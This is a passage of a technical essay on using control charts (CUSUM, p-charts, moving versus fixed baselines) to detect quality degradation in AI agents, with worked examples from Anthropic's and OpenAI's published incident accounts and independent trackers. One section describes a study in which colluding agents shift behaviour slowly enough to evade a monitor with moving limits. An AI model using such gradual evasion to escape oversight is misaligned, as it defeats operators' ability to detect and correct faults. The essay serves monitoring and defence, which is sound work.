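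*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of automated judging for hospitals, with people reviewing the cases the judge flags. It stresses that the judges themselves need validation and continuing oversight. But reviewing only the flagged cases can't reveal the defects a judge misses, so people also need to check a random sample of the outputs it passed.

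The operator can separate changes in the judge from changes in the agent by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old outputs whose verdicts people have agreed on. On 500 good outputs, the stricter judge above would flag about 45 instead of 25. The set needs defective outputs too, or it won't show whether the judge has started to miss more of them. Since the outputs are the same each time, the operator can compare the judge's old and new verdicts with McNemar's test. The same check works for human reviewers, provided they don't remember their earlier verdicts.

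### A hundred charts at once

False alarms become more frequent as a company adds separate charts for each task type, customer and tool. If it has 100 independent charts and each gives a false alarm once every 370 days on average, the company gets one about every 3.7 days.

To return to one false alarm in 370 days overall, each chart would need an ARL0 of 37,000 days. For a CUSUM, this adds less delay than one might expect, because ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold. In the running example, making false alarms 100 times rarer means raising the threshold from 110 to about 199 points, which increases the delay in detecting a doubling from 2.4 days to about 4.6. The delay would increase more on a p-chart. Some operators may prefer to keep the lower thresholds and make the first response to an alarm require little effort, for example by running the reference suite automatically before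 an engineer gets involved.

A funnel plot compares the death rates of many hospitals over a fixed period, with limits that depend on the number of patients. Some analysts monitor hospitals by making a new funnel plot for each period. Gomon and colleagues advise against this because every new plot is another chance for a false alarm. Similarly, a monthly league table of 100 equally good agents, with 5% limits, would wrongly single out about five of them each time.

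Splitting the data also leaves fewer outputs for each chart. Suppose 100 daily reviews are spread evenly over ten task types, and a fault doubles the defect rate in all of them. If false alarms across the ten charts combined are still 234 days apart, each chart takes about 24 days on average to signal. The first signal from any of the ten usually takes more than a week, while a single chart of all the reviews takes 2.4 days.

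Kellogg and colleagues suggest grouping tasks that rely on the same ability of the model. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Each task has only occasional reports of missing information, but when the hospital combines them, it finds that the errors occur once the input exceeds a certain length. The example doesn't test the method, but the statistical reasoning is sound. However, a combined chart dilutes the signal from a fault confined to a small share of traffic, so operators also need some charts for individual tasks.

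Real alarms on different charts are often related, since the agents may share a model, a tool or a judge. If twenty charts signal on the same morning, the operator should look for a shared cause before investigating each agent separately.

### Limits that move with the agent

Recalculating the baseline from recent data seems to address some of these problems, because the baseline will adjust if the mix of tasks changes or the first estimate of p0 was poor. But the control limits can also adjust to slow deterioration, so that the chart doesn't signal it.

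Helm and colleagues saw this in a simulation of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers, and at every step it asked another agent five questions. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time. Agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so the group had to keep learning to do its job. That learning set off repeated alarms on the chart with a fixed baseline.

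They then made one agent answer some questions with a meaningless phrase, starting at step 400 and increasing until it did so 75% of the time. When this attack built up over only 10 steps, the chart with moving limits signalled clearly. The chart largely missed a slower attack that built up over 800 steps, yet this one eventually left the other agents less accurate than the sudden attack did. They repeated the experiment 100 times at each of the two speeds, replacing the language model with a simpler program to save money. With limits at five standard deviations, the slow attack was hardly distinguishable on the chart from no attack at all.

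If the baseline covers only the latest w points, then once a shift has lasted for w points, the whole baseline comes from after the shift, and the chance of an alarm returns to its ordinary false alarm level. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same limitation, although it accumulates some evidence while the shift is entering the window. Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a group of bad agents can move the system by a given amount without being noticed if they do it slowly enough. One assumption is that the charted values are independent and stable when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge was not true in their own simulations. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack.

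In the running example, suppose the defect rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a day, from 5% to 10% over 100 days, and the p-chart takes its baseline from the previous 20 days. That baseline always stays about half a percentage point below the current rate. A p-chart takes about 114 days on average to detect a gap of that size, and by then the rate has doubled. The CUSUM with its fixed baseline usually signals within six weeks.

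Steiner and colleagues made the same observation about an earlier chart for heart surgery, which continually updated its estimate of normal performance. Updating helped if the first estimate was poor, but it let small, gradual changes go undetected.

Helm and colleagues suggest running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together, both with moving baselines, since one may catch a slow decline that the other misses. For a defect rate, a better pair is probably one chart with a moving baseline and one with a fixed baseline. The moving chart shows whether the rate has changed in the past few weeks, and the fixed one shows whether the agent is worse than when the operator last approved it. If only the fixed chart signals, the cause may be a slow decline in the agent or a gradual change in its tasks, and a risk-adjusted chart can help distinguish the two.

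## What have real cases of agent degradation shown?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of periods when users complained that a coding agent had become worse. Each time, users noticed a problem before the company's own tests detected one. The table lists the faults that Anthropic described in 2025 and 2026.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4–16 | 30–42 |
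| Stray characters in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty word selection, Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 | 9–10 |
| Faulty word selection, Opus 3 (suspected) | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 12 | 17–18 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limit in the prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

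### Three bugs at Anthropic in 2025

The first four rows come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On August 5, its system began sending some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Engineers began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on Anthropic's own platform by September 16.

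The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third made the code that picks each next word sometimes discard the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run beforehand, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

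Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports contradictory. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

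### How a small fault disappears in an overall rate

Suppose the agent in the running example had used Sonnet 4, and every output from a wrong server had been defective. If a fault spoils a share s of outputs, the defect rate becomes

$$p_1 = p_0 + s(1-p_0).$$

With s at 0.8%, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.76%. A CUSUM tuned to that rise needs about 3,200 reviews to detect it if false alarms are kept 234 days apart. At 100 reviews a day, detection would take 32 days, and Anthropic had begun deploying its fix by then. The CUSUM tuned to a rise to 10% would take about 55 days. If reviewers checked all 1,000 daily outputs, a suitably tuned chart would still need about a week.

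Those figures are for the worst case, since many of the misrouted requests probably still got good answers. If 20% of the misrouted requests failed instead of the usual 5%, the overall defect rate would rise by only 0.12 percentage points. Detecting that increase would take more than two months, even with every output reviewed.

The fault was much easier to detect at its peak. If 16% of outputs were spoiled, the defect rate would be 20.2%, and the running example's CUSUM would signal after about 60 reviews. But the load-balancing change that made the fault common came 24 days after the fault began.

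These calculations count each output as one request, but an agent may make dozens of requests to finish one task. If a task takes 20 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, about 15% of tasks include at least one misrouted request. The actual errors were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so the errors were concentrated in fewer conversations. Even so, about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected can therefore greatly understate a fault's effect on the people using an agent.

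### Charts for separate parts of the traffic

An operator can reduce this dilution by keeping separate charts for different servers or platforms. Suppose an agent runs on ten equally busy groups of servers, and a fault in one group raises its defect rate from 5% to 15%. The overall rate rises to 6%. With 100 reviews a day, a single CUSUM tuned to that rise takes about 23 days to signal. Ten CUSUMs, each with 10 reviews a day and tuned to a rise to 15%, would detect the fault in about 9 days, even with thresholds high enough to keep their combined false alarms 234 days apart.

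The advantage comes from the way the number of reviews depends on the size of the shift. If a fault affects a share s of traffic and raises the defect rate there by d, the number of reviews needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(sd)^2}\ \text{on the overall chart}, \qquad \frac{1}{s\,d^2}\ \text{when the affected part has its own chart}.$$

When s is one-tenth, a separate chart would be faster, but by less than the factor of ten this rule gives, because a large shift needs somewhat more reviews than the rule predicts and ten charts need higher thresholds than one. Separate charts are slower than the overall chart when a fault affects every group equally, so the operator should use both.

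In Anthropic's case, splitting the data by platform would have helped. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, wrong routing peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not affect those platforms. If platforms handle similar tasks and the defect rate rises on only one of them, a fault in the serving system becomes more likely and a change in the model less likely.

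Splitting outputs by both server type and request length would have revealed the most. Short requests on long-input servers would make up only about eight of the running example's 1,000 daily outputs. If their defect rate were 20%, a chart of only those outputs would signal after about 30 reviews, or four days. However, someone has to think of that combination in advance, and a company that charts every possible combination will have many false alarms. Customers could not have made this split, because they cannot see which server answers them.

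### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The 2026 faults were in the agent's software and instructions, and did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

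Anthropic had made that change deliberately and knew the date, so it did not need a chart to find it. The disagreement was about how much quality to give up for speed. A chart of users' results might still have shown that quality fell more in practice than in the tests.

The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning from the conversation once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn as well. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and engineers took over a week to find the cause.

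Only resumed sessions had this bug, so an overall defect rate would have diluted it too. But the bug also caused a change that could be measured without human review. Claude Code normally reuses text that the server has already processed, which is cheaper, and deleting the reasoning prevented this reuse on each turn. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users ran out of their usage allowance faster than expected. Cache misses can be counted for every request, so a chart of their rate can detect a much smaller change than a chart of 100 daily reviews. It would give engineers a date and a place to look, though it would not show that the answers had become worse.

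On April 16, Anthropic added a line limiting message length to the agent's standing instructions. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss in performance. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Anthropic published no margin of error. A drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in both models.

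A 3-point drop is hard to measure because an agent's results vary so much between attempts. InstaLILY, a company that sells agents, reports that 26% of task verdicts flipped between attempts by the same agent at the same settings. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that figure. If that rate is typical, a paired test with a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point drop needs about 2,500 runs of each version, such as 500 tasks run five times each.

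Daily reviews would also have been slow to detect the same loss. If the new line had raised the defect rate from 5% to 8%, the running example's CUSUM would have taken about five and a half days to signal, but Anthropic withdrew the line after four.

The first two changes were both active from March 26 to April 7, so reversing the first did not restore normal performance. Operators therefore need a dated log of every change to the agent. A CUSUM gives one estimate of when a shift began, which can be misleading if several shifts happened within a few weeks.

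In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce what users experienced. After the 2025 bugs, it said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems, because a test that bypasses the normal routing cannot detect a routing error. In 2026, two unrelated internal experiments made the deleted reasoning hard to reproduce, and the company decided to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. Requests from a reference suite need to take the same path through the system as a customer's requests, with the same software version and settings.

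### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model on September 15, 2025, but the company's usage figures showed no immediate sign of a problem. A team spent a week proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time. On October 31, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team had found several small faults and some changes in how people used the agent, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

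OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. A separate analysis of user retention gave the finding some support. That support matters because, with so many comparisons, some differences would appear by chance.

Another contributor was compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, Codex asks the model to summarise it and starts again from the summary. Evaluations showed that performance fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used it. More frequent compaction can raise the overall defect rate without any change to the agent, as can a growing share of hard tasks.

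A risk-adjusted chart should not count compaction as a sign of a hard task, because an agent that wastes space in its conversations will need compaction more often. A separate chart of the share of sessions with compaction would keep that change visible.

The team also found a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer. It affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if every affected output counted as a defect, a 5% defect rate would rise by at most 0.24 points. With 100 reviews a day, a CUSUM would take over three months to detect that increase.

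A narrower measure could detect the same bug within two days. Suppose a program checks all 1,000 daily outputs for characters from an unexpected language and normally finds them in one output in 10,000. If the operator raises an alarm on any day with two or more such outputs, a false alarm occurs about once every 214 days. If the bug puts these characters in another 0.25% of outputs, an average day has 2.6 such outputs, and the alarm comes after about 1.4 days on average. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process after it had a similar bug. Such a test is easy to run, but it detects only faults whose symptoms someone has anticipated.

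Tibo gives much of the credit to an improved feedback command, which let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. An operator could chart the daily number of reports, but that number depends on publicity as well as the agent's quality. If reports arrive independently and average 100 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of 10 and an upper three-sigma limit of 130. OpenAI also ran a campaign to make the command better known, and such a campaign could push the count past that limit even if the agent hadn't changed.

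### A daily tracker run by outsiders

Customers can test an agent themselves without the companies' internal data. MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real programming work, and publishes the pass rate. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that Anthropic's 2025 postmortem prompted the project and that MarginLab is not affiliated with the companies that make the models.

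In early 2026, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. In the discussion, which frontpage reproduces, a commenter who identified as a co-author of SWE-bench said that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

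Suppose the pass rate fell from 58% to 54%, so that the failure rate rose from 42% to 46%. With 50 independent runs a day, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, almost twice the size of the change. The table shows how long a p-chart and a CUSUM chart would take to detect the change. In each row, the CUSUM is tuned to this shift and has the same false alarm rate as the p-chart.

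| p-chart threshold, in 50 runs | Mean days between false alarms | p-chart, mean days to an alarm | CUSUM, mean days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 failures (three-sigma limit) | 710 | 126 | 23 |
| 31 failures | 290 | 60 | 18 |

A CUSUM would detect the fall in a day or two at 1,500 runs a day, the lower end of the range the SWE-bench commenter recommended, but that would cost 30 times as much.

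MarginLab uses significance tests instead of control charts. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change needed for significance at the 5% level as 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 for a week's 350 and 2.3 for the 1,400 runs in 28 days. If the runs were independent, the two larger samples would need changes of about 5.2 and 2.6 points. The daily figure will cross its threshold by chance about once every two or three weeks, so a single bad day is weak evidence of a real decline. The 28-day average is more useful, because a lasting 4-point fall moves it by 2.3 points after about 16 days, close to the CUSUM's delay.

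A monthly drop of 4 points is also less convincing if the baseline is itself an estimate. If MarginLab knew the earlier rate exactly, 1,500 runs at 54% would be about three standard errors below 58%. If the 58% also came from 1,500 runs, the difference would be only about 2.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence for anyone who checks the tracker every day.

All these calculations assume independent runs, but the tracker appears to use the same 50 tasks every day. In its advice on evaluations, Anthropic splits a model's score on a question into its average over endless attempts and a random part that varies between attempts. When the tasks repeat, the averages stay the same from day to day, and only the random part adds noise. InstaLILY's figure of 26% allows a rough estimate of that noise. Two attempts at a task with pass probability q differ with probability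 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of one attempt, so the average variance is half of 26%, or 0.13, compared with 0.24 for independent tasks. The daily pass rate would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 7, and the CUSUM in the second row would detect the fall in about 12 days instead of 18.

Repeating the same tasks can also make a problem with a few of them look like a general decline. If an outside software package changes and two of the 50 tasks go from passing every day to always failing, the tracker will show a lasting 4-point drop even though Claude Code is as good as before. Running the same tasks for longer would make the drop more certain but wouldn't show whether it applies to other work. MarginLab can check by looking at each task's results, since a general decline should cause slightly more failures on many tasks.

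The tracker always uses the latest version of Claude Code and the newest leading model. This suits customers who want to know how the current product performs, but the baseline has to change with every new model. A drop in performance could also come from the model, the servers or the software that connects them.

The forum users disagreed about what should count as degradation. The SWE-bench commenter attributed some random variation to overloaded servers, and others replied that they wanted the tracker to detect worse results under heavy load. If the load has always varied, its effect is part of the baseline, and only a lasting increase would be a shift. Testing at the same hour every day would miss a fault that appears only at busy times.

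Brown plots daily pass rates for both agents in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, using a stock-style chart where each bar runs from yesterday's rate to today's. This draws attention to daily changes, which are mostly noise in samples of this size. Each bar has a 90% confidence interval. Even if an agent never changed, about nine or ten of the 95 intervals would miss its true pass rate.

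### Detectors tested on deliberate faults

None of the three company accounts describes a control chart, so the detection delays given for those cases are calculations. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how well several detectors caught deliberately created faults. They had AI agents write programs that carried out tasks without calling a language model at every step. They then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

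One of the tasks was the arcade game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. In one altered version, for example, the divers swam away from the submarine. The changes produced 295 failures, and the detectors missed very different shares of them:

| Detector | Failures missed |
|---|---|
| CUSUM on task progress | 67% |
| Trained anomaly detector | 52% |
| EWMA on task progress | 46% |
| Alarm when an episode has less than half the usual successes | 7% |
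| General monitor of many recorded variables | 3% |

The test design probably explains much of the poor performance of the CUSUM and EWMA. A program completed only about two rescues per episode, and a detector got credit for a failure only if it raised an alarm in at least half of ten episodes. This favours a rule that judges each episode separately over charts that need time to accumulate evidence. The rule that missed only 7% is essentially a Shewhart chart, which is the right choice for very large shifts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a well-tuned CUSUM would handle a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 10%.

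The general monitor detected nearly every failure, but it also raised alarms in 73% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. Like the tests that detect a changed model behind an API, it detects change whether or not the change causes harm.

The agents wrote checks to test the assumptions behind their programs, but in four of the five task areas, the checks in programs written by OpenAI's Codex missed between 52% and 89% of failures. In Seaquest, the checks in new programs missed 69%. This fell to 6% when the researchers told Codex that an alarm was the only way to call it back for repairs, mainly because the programs then checked whether rescues were still happening. An operator who asks an agent to monitor itself should therefore ask it to check results, where results are visible.

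Cao and colleagues also estimated how much late detection reduces task success. They replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed just before day 4 and an alarm called the agent to repair its program. They measured task success over the ten days as a share of what the program would have achieved with no change. In Seaquest, this share was 35% with no repair, 81% when the general monitor raised the alarm, and 86% when the agent was called on the day of the change. Waiting one, two or three days after the monitor's alarm lowered the share by 5, 14 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

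They also tried a language model, GLM-5.2, as the detector. It read hourly summaries from a simulated computing service and reported after each day whether the service had changed. In 57% of 46 deployments, it reported a change during the three days before one occurred. If its errors were independent from day to day, this rate is equivalent to about one false alarm every four days. A language model used to detect degradation from logs needs a measured ARL0 as much as any chart does.

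A much simpler rule did as well as the general monitor. It raised an alarm when a day's task success fell below half its level on the preceding days, and it kept 82% of the original task success. The rule worked only because these faults were so severe. If an agent's defect rate doubles from 5% to 10%, its success rate falls only from 95% to 90%, and this rule would never raise an alarm.
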